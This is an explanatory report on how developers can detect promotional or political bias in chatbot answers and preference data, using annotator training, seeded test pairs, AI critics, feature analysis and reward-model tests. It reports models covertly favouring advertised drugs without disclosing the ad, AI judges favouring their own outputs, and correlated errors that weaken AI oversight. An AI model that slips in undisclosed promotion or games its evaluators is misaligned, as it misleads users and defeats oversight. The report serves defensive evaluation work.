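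Before writing, some participants read that the assistant was biased, and others learned it straight after writing. Neither approach reduced how far participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

This is strong evidence about persuasion but weaker evidence about detection, because the researchers measured whether people's opinions changed, not whether they noticed the slant. In the book experiment, labels and a warning increased detection without significantly changing what people chose. Warning annotators might likewise help them detect bias without significantly changing which answers they choose.

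Annotators may also be less exposed to this kind of influence, because they read a model's answers rather than write with its help. In the first of the two experiments, with 1,485 participants, opinions shifted more among people who wrote with the assistant than among people who only read a list of its arguments. However, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted none of the suggestions.

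A general warning can also make people doubt accurate information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a warning about misleading information on social media lowered people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. We should expect this when a warning gives people no way to tell the two apart. An annotator told only that some answers contain hidden advertising has no new reason to treat the Coinleaf answer differently from the recommendation to the couple with two currencies. The reminder that Hube and colleagues gave crowd workers was more specific because it described the likely source of their own errors.

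### Lessons in manipulation techniques

Psychologists have tried to teach people to recognise manipulation techniques before they encounter them, an approach called inoculation. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds each, covering emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The examples were humorous and non-political.

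In the first five experiments, 5,416 people in the United States watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative version or a neutral version of similar content and length. This is close to the design needed to test preference annotators, because the two versions differed in little besides the manipulation.

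People who had seen the lesson were better at recognising the techniques, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations depending on the video. This means the average viewer did better than 61% to 75% of the control group. Viewers' judgements of which posts were trustworthy improved less, by 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations. The lessons therefore seem to have improved detection more than penalisation.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers received a single question asking which technique a headline used. Across 22,632 answers from viewers and a matched control group, the improvement was small, about 4.5 percentage points if half the control group answered correctly. All six test headlines contained a manipulation technique, so this part of the study couldn't show whether viewers had also become more likely to see manipulation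 in headlines that had none.

Researchers disagree about whether such lessons make people better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, that teach people how misinformation works. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart, but became more inclined to call headlines false, including true ones. In one of the studies, players rated 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and the original researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis.

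The reanalysis also suggests that suspicion grows most when true and false headlines are hard to tell apart. In an experiment with two sets of headlines, *Bad News* made people more suspicious of the harder set and had little effect on the easier one. If training raters to spot bias works the same way, most of its false alarms will be on ambiguous answers, such as a one-sided answer to a question where the evidence favours one side.

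Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a new experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality. An earlier study in India had found a clear gain in discrimination, but it gave everyone one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. The new experiment swapped the order of the sets for half the participants. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion didn't change significantly either. Each test had only two true headlines, as in many of these studies, so any one result is unreliable.

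Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this a serious rebuttal but points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes the method. If their test items shared a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, more experiments using such items wouldn't correct it. He also cites an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues in which training made people more sceptical without improving their discrimination.

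The case for the videos is stronger than for the games because the 2023 reanalysis covered only the games. But the videos taught people to spot crude techniques in short posts, and a chatbot can promote Coinleaf in measured language over several paragraphs.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the games failed partly because *Bad News* teaches little about how to recognise true news, and because its warning signs also appear in reputable newspapers. A course that teaches raters a list of warning signs for biased answers could fail in the same way, since the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment used many of the same persuasion techniques as the partisan ones.

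People may also fail to use what they have learned unless someone asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculation helps people recognise a technique in a direct test, but tested whether they also notice it unprompted while browsing. As their title indicates, the benefits there were limited. Similarly, a trained annotator who is asked only to choose "the better answer" isn't prompted to look for bias, so training probably needs to be paired with a separate question about it.

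### Examples, feedback and experience

Another approach is to show people examples and tell them the right answers. The best-known tests of this in language work ask people whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found that untrained evaluators did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones. They tried three kinds of brief training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. The best raised accuracy to only 55%, and the improvement wasn't significant across all three kinds of text. If evaluators mistook human and machine texts for each other equally often, 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25.

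Feedback has also had small effects on judgements of news. Leder and colleagues (2024) added feedback exercises to *Bad News* and reported that people got better at telling reliable news from misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues list the significant gains in those experiments as 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, which they call negligible. They are more hopeful about inductive learning, in which people see many examples with feedback and work out the difference instead of learning rules. In other work by Seabrooke's team, this markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Nobody has shown that it would work for promotion, where the difference may lie in what the answer leaves out.

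Long experience seems to help more than brief training. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people with no special training judged whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. These annotators and Clark's evaluators judged texts from different generations of models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to experience. But the result still suggests that developers may do better to recruit people who already know the material than to train those who don't. For promotion, that means recruiting people who know the market, which heavy use of chatbots doesn't teach.

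Experience helps less when the standard is unclear. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021) created BABE, a dataset of 3,700 news sentences that experts on media bias labelled as biased or not. The experts' agreement was about 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. That is low, though roughly double the 0.21 or so in an earlier dataset labelled by crowd workers. People can learn from their mistakes in spotting machine-written text because they can eventually find out whether a machine wrote it. There is often no such fact to settle whether a sentence about immigration is biased, so experts can't learn in the same way.

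### When biased answers are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

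In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced this low-prevalence effect mainly to a change of threshold. Observers who rarely found a tool came to need more evidence before reporting one, although their underlying ability stayed about the same. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice worked. Tools were common in the practice, and observers learned after each picture whether they had been right.

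Reading answers for bias isn't the same as searching pictures, but if rare targets are also easier to miss in text, many of the hit rates in this field are too high to expect where bias is rare. About 82% of the articles in the newspaper propaganda corpus came from propagandistic outlets, and every sentence in the Wikipedia test contained a biased word. An annotator who meets unwarranted promotion once in 200 answers would probably catch a smaller share of it than the readers in those studies did.

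Seeded test pairs have the same drawback, because they make bias more common. If 1% of ordinary pairs contain promotion and the developer replaces 10% of the pairs with seeded ones, annotators will see promotion about eleven times as often. Their hit rate on the seeds may therefore be higher than their hit rate before the test. While the seeds are in use, they may also help annotators catch real promotion. The developer can measure how much the frequency of seeds affects hit rates by giving one group few seeds and another many, then comparing the two groups.

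The practice bursts would be easy to copy. Annotators could start each shift by judging a dozen answers, half of them biased, and see the correct verdict after each one.

### How a team would measure its raters

To test whether a training course works, a developer should assign annotators to it at random, so that the keenest don't all end up in the trained group. The test needs biased answers to measure hits and fair answers to measure false alarms. Some of the fair answers should recommend a single product with good reason, so that annotators can't score well by flagging every brand name. The biased answers should promote many different products, because annotators who have seen one exposed, such as Coinleaf, will recognise its name.

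The number of seeds depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a rate p and a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, the required number of independent judgements is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

To estimate a hit rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points, the developer needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246, judgements of biased answers. To estimate a false alarm rate of 5% to within 2.5 points, the developer needs about 292 judgements of fair answers.

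These numbers apply only if the judgements are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person. Twenty judgements from one careful reader provide less information about a whole workforce than twenty from different people. If each rater supplies k judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the 246 judgements needed rise to about 713, so the developer would need 36 raters instead of 13. Reusing the same few seeds causes a similar problem, because the result then depends on how obvious those seeds are.

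Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 30%, a developer needs about 290 independent judgements from trained raters and another 290 from untrained raters.

Measuring one annotator is harder still. After 30 seeded pairs, an annotator with a measured hit rate of 20% could plausibly have a true rate from 6% to 34%. If she judges 60 pairs a day and one in 20 is seeded, she will need 82 working days to judge 246 seeded pairs. A developer can therefore learn within a week or so whether a course has worked for a large team, but shouldn't dismiss or promote anyone based on a few seeded pairs.

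Raters should also be retested some weeks after training. In one study that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the extra suspicion that *Bad News* produced had disappeared after nine weeks, and real improvements may fade too.

### Selecting and paying raters

A developer could keep only its most reliable annotators instead of training everyone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotation responses don't reflect any real preference, because people will give a judgement when asked, whether or not they hold a view. One sign of this is an annotator giving very different ratings to equivalent items. Using two existing datasets, they showed that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

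So the choice of annotators can matter a great deal. The figures alone don't show that the new verdicts were better, and removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistency check can't catch someone who consistently applies an unintended meaning of "helpful".

A consistency check could remove the annotators who catch bias. Suppose an annotator picks the neutral answer whenever she notices promotion and the promotional one whenever she doesn't. If she sees the same pair twice and her chance d of noticing is the same each time, she will make the same choice twice with probability d² + (1 − d)². That is 100% for an annotator who never notices promotion, but only 50% for one who notices it half the time. A developer who kept the more consistent of the two would lose the one who was catching bias. Annotators who remember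 their first choice will be more consistent than this, but the one who never notices promotion will still be more consistent than the one who sometimes does.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes consistency checks for another purpose, to find out whether annotators are paying attention. Developers commonly have experts check a sample of the work, but two careful people can prefer different answers, so disagreement with an expert is weak evidence of carelessness. In the paper's model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. This reasonably describes someone who is tired or clicking through, but not an attentive annotator who is misled by promotion, because her errors all favour the promotional answer.

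Seeded pairs avoid both difficulties because the developer knows which answer an editor made promotional, even though it may not know which answer an annotator should prefer.

Liu and colleagues also compare ways of paying annotators for quality, including a fixed bonus for reaching a target and pay that rises steadily with the measured score. They calculate how far each falls short of the ideal case, in which the developer could observe quality perfectly. Quadrupling the number of checked judgements cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus. This theoretical result depends on the assumptions of their model, but it favours steadily rising pay when each annotator completes only a few dozen seeded pairs.

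What the developer pays for matters as much as the shape of the bonus. If the developer pays only for hits, annotators will do best by flagging everything. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate removes that incentive, but the more suspicious annotator in the first table would still score 25 points, up from 15 before her training. If the developer subtracts twice the false alarm rate, she scores 0, the untrained annotator scores 10 and the one who discriminates better scores 40. The right weight depends on how rare bias is and how much it costs to review a false alarm.

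Working conditions may also affect judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged strain, for example from labelling distressing material, could change what annotators reward. If annotators under the same conditions drift in the same direction, they will still agree with one another, so checking agreement won't reveal the problem. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measured effect. A developer that already uses seeded pairs could look for one with little extra work by comparing hit and false alarm rates at the beginning and end of a shift.

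## What can AI assistance and dataset-wide checks find that single annotators cannot?

Even a perfectly trained annotator would miss some biases, because no single answer contains them. Suppose four budgeting apps are equally good, and a chatbot recommends one to each user with a fair comparison and a sensible reason. If it recommends Coinleaf to 70 out of 100 users, it is promoting Coinleaf, but an annotator who judges each answer separately might find no fault in any of them. Finding the bias requires counting the recommendations across all the answers.

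### A bias that only a count can show

Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues measured this kind of bias in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment options both times (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The ad summarised the drug and its uses but contained no request to choose it, according to AboutPharma's *IA e farmaci, come la pubblicità nel prompt orienta le raccomandazioni cliniche*.

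In the main experiment, the models had to recommend one of four named drugs. They chose the advertised drug in 35.0% of answers without the ad and 47.6% with it. AboutPharma says these figures come from 13 scenarios in which every option was clinically valid, while Shryock says they come from all 33 scenarios. AboutPharma's account fits the other results better, because the scenarios about supplements produced much lower rates.

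The study had no human raters, but its results imply that a single answer would be weak evidence of whether the model had seen an ad. Suppose an annotator knows that the model recommends the advertised drug 47.6% of the time after seeing an ad and 35.0% of the time otherwise, and thinks it equally likely that the model did or didn't see one. If an answer recommends the advertised drug, the probability that the model saw the ad rises from 50% to 0.476 / (0.476 + 0.350), or about 58%. If it recommends another drug, the probability falls to about 45%.

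Checking the answers for medical appropriateness wouldn't have helped much either. When the advertised drug was a poor or unsafe choice, such as semaglutide for a frail elderly patient with diabetes, the models followed clinical guidelines in 95.6% of answers with the ad and 94.1% without it. They endorsed supplements that had no scientific support in 1.6% of answers with an ad for the supplement and 2.2% without one. The ads changed the models' choices mainly where several choices were acceptable. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* concludes that an answer can pass a check for medical appropriateness and still reflect advertising.

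The wording of the answers gave some evidence of the ads' influence. When three of the models explained their choices in free text, they repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims if they had chosen the advertised drug and 19.4% if they had chosen another. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a doctor who recommends a drug for good reasons will mention the same benefits as its advertiser. A better comparison would be with answers in which the models chose the same drug when no ad was shown.

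When the prompt contained an ad, only 29.9% of the free-text answers mentioned it. The rate was 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 28.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.2% for GPT-4.1. An annotator who could see the ad in the prompt could at least compare it with the answer. If a model had learned during training to favour a drug, the annotator would have no ad to compare with the answer, and the model's stated reasons might all be medically sound.

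### How many answers a test needs

To find such a bias, a developer can put the same questions to a model with and without the suspected influence and compare the results. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that choose the drug in the two conditions, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 35% and 48%, n is 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2496) / 0.0169, or about 220. With the unrounded 47.6%, n is about 236.

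AboutPharma lists large differences between models that are not visible in the average. The last column below is based on the assumption that each model chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad.

| Model | Change with the ad | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +35.3 points | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +18.1 points | 115 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8.5 points | 514 |
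| GPT-5.2 | +3.1 points | 3,780 |

A developer could detect the largest of these changes in an afternoon but might easily miss the smallest, which could still affect many people if millions used the model. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

The answers must also be independent. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that in four combinations of model and scenario, including one about the heart failure drug dapagliflozin, the ad raised the advertised drug's share from 0% to 100%. A developer who asked only the dapagliflozin question, 220 times with the ad and 220 times without, would measure a very large effect but learn almost nothing about other drugs. Asking many different questions a few times each would be more informative. Using the same questions in both conditions removes differences in the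 drugs' initial popularity, but the ad may still work better on some questions than others.

Omar and colleagues could measure the effect of the ad without deciding which drug was best, because the answers without the ad provided a baseline. A bias from training has no such baseline. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, describes a pattern of recommendations that, whatever its cause, makes a model "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer". But the audit cannot show which treatments the models should recommend. Similarly, recommending Coinleaf 70 times out of 100 would be too often if four apps were equally good, but not often enough if Coinleaf were the only safe one.

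Swapping the names is a partial substitute for a baseline. The developer could describe four fictional apps to the model, give the name "Coinleaf" to each description in turn, and check whether the model recommends an app more often when it has that name. Such a preference can't come from the app's features. The test would miss favouritism that works through features, for example if the model had learned to overvalue something that only Coinleaf offers.

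### AI critics

Unlike counting, an AI critic might help an annotator judge the answer in front of her by listing possible faults before she chooses. It could point out that the budgeting answer names Coinleaf at every step and never mentions another app, or that an answer about rent caps leaves out the argument about new construction. The second comment would be especially useful, because an annotator who doesn't know that argument can't notice that it's missing.

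OpenAI did much of the early work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more faults than people who worked without them. Some of the summaries had been written by people for the experiment to be deliberately misleading, so this is the closest of these tests to slanted answers. The researchers also found evidence that models could recognise some faults without being able to describe them, so an answer may have faults even when the model lists none.

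In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant errors in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each error as if they had just found it. They then trained an LLM critic on human ratings of its comments. For errors that models had made naturally, raters preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more errors than paid human reviewers did.

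But the critic also invented errors, and a false complaint can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgement. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and invented fewer. The critic also found hundreds of faults in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated "flawless", and most of those examples did not involve code.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. This suggests that a critic meant to catch promotion should show the annotator which apps the answer left out, rather than announce that the answer is biased.

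These three experiments tested summaries, code and factual claims, so we can't tell from them how well critics find promotion or slant. A developer could adapt the planted-error method of McAleese and colleagues quite directly. Editors would add unwarranted promotion to neutral answers and describe each change, and the developer would train a critic to produce similar descriptions. The training data would also need fair recommendations as counterexamples, or the critic might flag every brand name.

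An invented example shows how much a critic could help, and why the annotator still has to check its claims. Suppose the annotator alone flags 20% of biased answers and 5% of fair ones. The critic, independently of her, flags 60% of biased answers and 15% of fair ones. The first row below shows her results without the critic. In the second row, she accepts all of the critic's flags. In the third, she checks each one and accepts 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones.

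| Annotator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Learned penalty, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Accepts every complaint | 68% | 19% | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Checks each complaint | 58% | 8% | 1.63 | 1.18 |

The annotator who checks the critic's complaints misses slightly more bias but raises far fewer false alarms. In practice she would be hurried, and she might stop reading closely once she got used to the critic being right. Her own 20% would then fall, and the team would depend on what the critic flagged. The team could test for this with seeded pairs on which the critic is set to raise no complaints.

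### When the judge shares the bias

The main objection to AI critics and judges is that they may have the same bias as the answers they assess. Developers train different models on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output. If a chatbot has learned to treat Coinleaf as the obvious choice, a critic built from the same model may not flag an answer that does the same.

Models can also favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than expected by chance. The more training improved this ability, the more the models favoured their own summaries. A developer that uses its model to judge that model's answers should therefore expect some favouritism, although a strong model may also prefer its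 own answers because they are better.

Comparing AI judges from several developers can reveal whether they favour their own developer's chatbot. Suppose three developers' models each score answers from all three chatbots. If every judge gives its own developer's chatbot an unusually high score compared with what the other two judges give it, the favouritism will be visible even if nobody knows the right scores.

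The comparison works less well for a bias that all the judges share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

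This limits what a second judge adds. Suppose each of two judges misses 40% of biased answers. Both will miss only 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same answers, in which case the second judge catches nothing new. The real figure will lie between these two, and the developer could measure it with seeded pairs.

In the drug study, advertising moved Google's models most and Anthropic's least, so anyone comparing developers would have seen that something was wrong with the more susceptible models. But it pushed most of the tested models towards the advertised drug, so agreement among judges from different companies wouldn't prove that an answer was free of advertising influence. An AI judge that reads the Coinleaf answer is also exposed to advertising, much as those models were, and this might affect its verdict. Omar and colleagues didn't test models as judges,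 so we don't know whether it would.

Shared bias matters less when a model only has to count. To find out how often a chatbot recommends Coinleaf, a developer can have another model read 100,000 answers and record which app each one names. The second model doesn't have to judge whether a recommendation is fair, so its count could be accurate even if it also favours Coinleaf, and people would then interpret the result.

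### Finding the features that predict the winner

A developer can also search the preference data for the features annotators have been rewarding. Each annotator sees only her own pairs, but a statistical model fitted to all of them can find habits that nobody knew the annotators had. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has the related aim of expressing and editing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language.

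The method of Movva and colleagues has four steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that rebuilds each difference from a few features chosen from a larger set, which tends to produce features that people can interpret.
3. Have a language model read the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describe it in words, such as "is more informal" or "declines the request".
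4. Estimate how well each feature predicts which answer annotators chose.

The last step resembles the Bradley-Terry model. If f₁, f₂ and so on measure how much more of each feature answer A has than answer B, then

log-odds that A wins = β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …

A positive β means annotators tend to choose answers with more of that feature when the other features are equal. Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that a small number of such features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Some preferences differed between datasets. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but the annotators of an Anthropic dataset didn't. Users of LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples made models trained on the data much safer without reducing their general ability.

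*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does something similar with sentences instead of numerical features. A language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices, such as "prefer the answer with more detail". AI annotators then apply these principles, and the principles that best reproduce the original choices go into a short list that people can inspect for bias.

For promotion, the developer could skip the search and define the feature as "recommends one product without comparing it with others". The resulting β directly measures the annotators' combined penalty. In the earlier example where one annotator in five notices the promotion, the promotional answer wins 41% of quality-matched pairs, so β is −0.37. The developer needs only about 240 such pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 41% win rate from 50%. The developer would then learn that annotators as a group penalise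 promotion weakly, even though most never noticed it.

Ordinary data are harder to interpret. A positive β may mean that annotators like promotion, or that promotional answers are better in ways the other features don't capture. Where promotion and quality always go together, neither a regression nor a reward model can separate them. The developer also has to read some of the pairs behind each feature, because a feature that a model has labelled "recommends specific tools" will contain justified recommendations as well as promotional ones.

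A search for features can also miss the bias. It looks for differences between the two answers in a pair, so if both promote Coinleaf equally hard, subtracting one from the other removes the promotion. Only a count across all the answers would find it. The search can also miss rare biases, because the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something that appears in one pair out of a thousand.

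### Testing the reward model with matched pairs

Feature analysis describes what annotators chose, but the reward model may have learned something else from their choices. For example, Hahm and colleagues gave their reward model pairs of answers that differed in little except repetition of the word "AI". The model favoured the repetition, although its labeller didn't.

A developer can test for promotion in the same way, using quality-matched pairs that were kept out of training and cover many products and questions. For each pair, it subtracts the reward model's score for the neutral answer from its score for the promotional one. An average difference near zero means that promotion has little overall effect on the score, while a positive average means that promotion raises it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference is in log-odds, so the developer can compare it with the penalty it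 wanted annotators to apply.

Testing the reward model needs fewer examples than testing annotators, because the model produces a precise score instead of a single choice. If the score difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, the developer needs about 7.84 / 0.37², or 58 pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.37. The scores also cost almost nothing, so the developer could repeat the test after every round of training.

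The average could still mislead, because an editor who removes promotion also changes the length and wording of an answer. Three further comparisons would help to separate these effects:

| Comparison | What a difference in score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same answer with "Coinleaf" replaced by another app's name | The reward model favours or penalises the name itself |
| A neutral answer before and after an edit that adds no promotion | The reward model is reacting to the editing |
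| A justified recommendation and an equally good answer that names no app | The reward model is rewarding or penalising all recommendations |

The developer can also measure how much added quality would offset the penalty for promotion. It could take a neutral answer, add useful budgeting advice a paragraph at a time, and record how much the score rises. If one good paragraph raises the score by 0.4 points and promotion lowers it by 0.37, a single extra paragraph is enough to offset the penalty. This is more informative than knowing that the reward model prefers the neutral answer in most matched pairs, because the chatbot can write longer or better promotional answers during training.

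Matched pairs are harder to build for political slant because the evidence may be stronger on one side, in which case a good reward model should score the two versions differently. This could happen if an editor took an answer with five arguments for rent caps and one against, reversed the balance, and compared the scores. The comparison is cleaner when the two versions differ in politics but are equally well supported, such as two letters asking a council to adopt or reject a cap.

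### Political tests of finished models

A chatbot can become biased even when the reward model penalises bias, so developers also test the finished chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests for political bias in the autumn of 2025. Both used an AI model to grade the answers, but they looked for bias in different ways.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic ranged from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones from liberal and conservative viewpoints. An OpenAI model graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing its own political opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to engage without good reason.

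OpenAI reported that its models stayed nearly objective on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts affected them more than strongly charged conservative prompts did. By its measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

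That last figure depends heavily on how many conversations concern politics. If only one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. The figure also counts only answers in which the grader found a fault. The grader could find no fault in any single answer when a preference is spread thinly over thousands of them, like the models' preference for an advertised drug.

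Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compared answers to different prompts, whereas an ordinary preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt. It used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. For example, one user might ask for an essay in favour of a rent cap and another for an essay against it. A preference annotator who saw two drafts of the first essay could choose the better one without learning that the model writes a weaker essay for the other side.

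Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had helped both sides equally well, and also recorded refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views. These were the scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The small differences between the top scores mean little. A score of 94% on 1,350 independent pass-or-fail pairs would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points, and the real margin is wider because the pairs are not independent, with nine sharing each topic.

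Claude was grading itself along with its competitors, so Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual cases. Human raters agreed with one another on only 85%. The agreement between the models makes it less likely that Claude's scores came from favouring its own style, but both models could still be making the same mistakes about what balance looks like. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall is a useful outside check because ordinary Americans made the judgements. Its participants also saw Google's models as the most neutral, although they rated earlier models and different answers.

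A developer's test of its own model is most convincing when it compares a new model with an older one. If the prompts and grader stay the same and the new model scores worse, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody agrees on what a perfect score would mean. The test is weaker evidence that a model is unbiased, because the developer chose the topics, the definition of fairness and often the grader, and may have trained the model on similar prompts. Anthropic published its prompts and grading method, so outsiders can repeat the test with another grader, but publication also makes it easier for a developer to train a model to do well on the test.

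Both tests concern only politics, but opposing requests would also work well for testing promotion. A developer could ask its chatbot for critical reviews of its own product and a rival's, or have users with identical needs say they are leaning towards one or the other. It could then measure whether the model criticises the rival more readily or talks more users out of choosing it. Someone outside the company should grade the answers, because this is the subject on which the developer and its model are most likely to share a bias.
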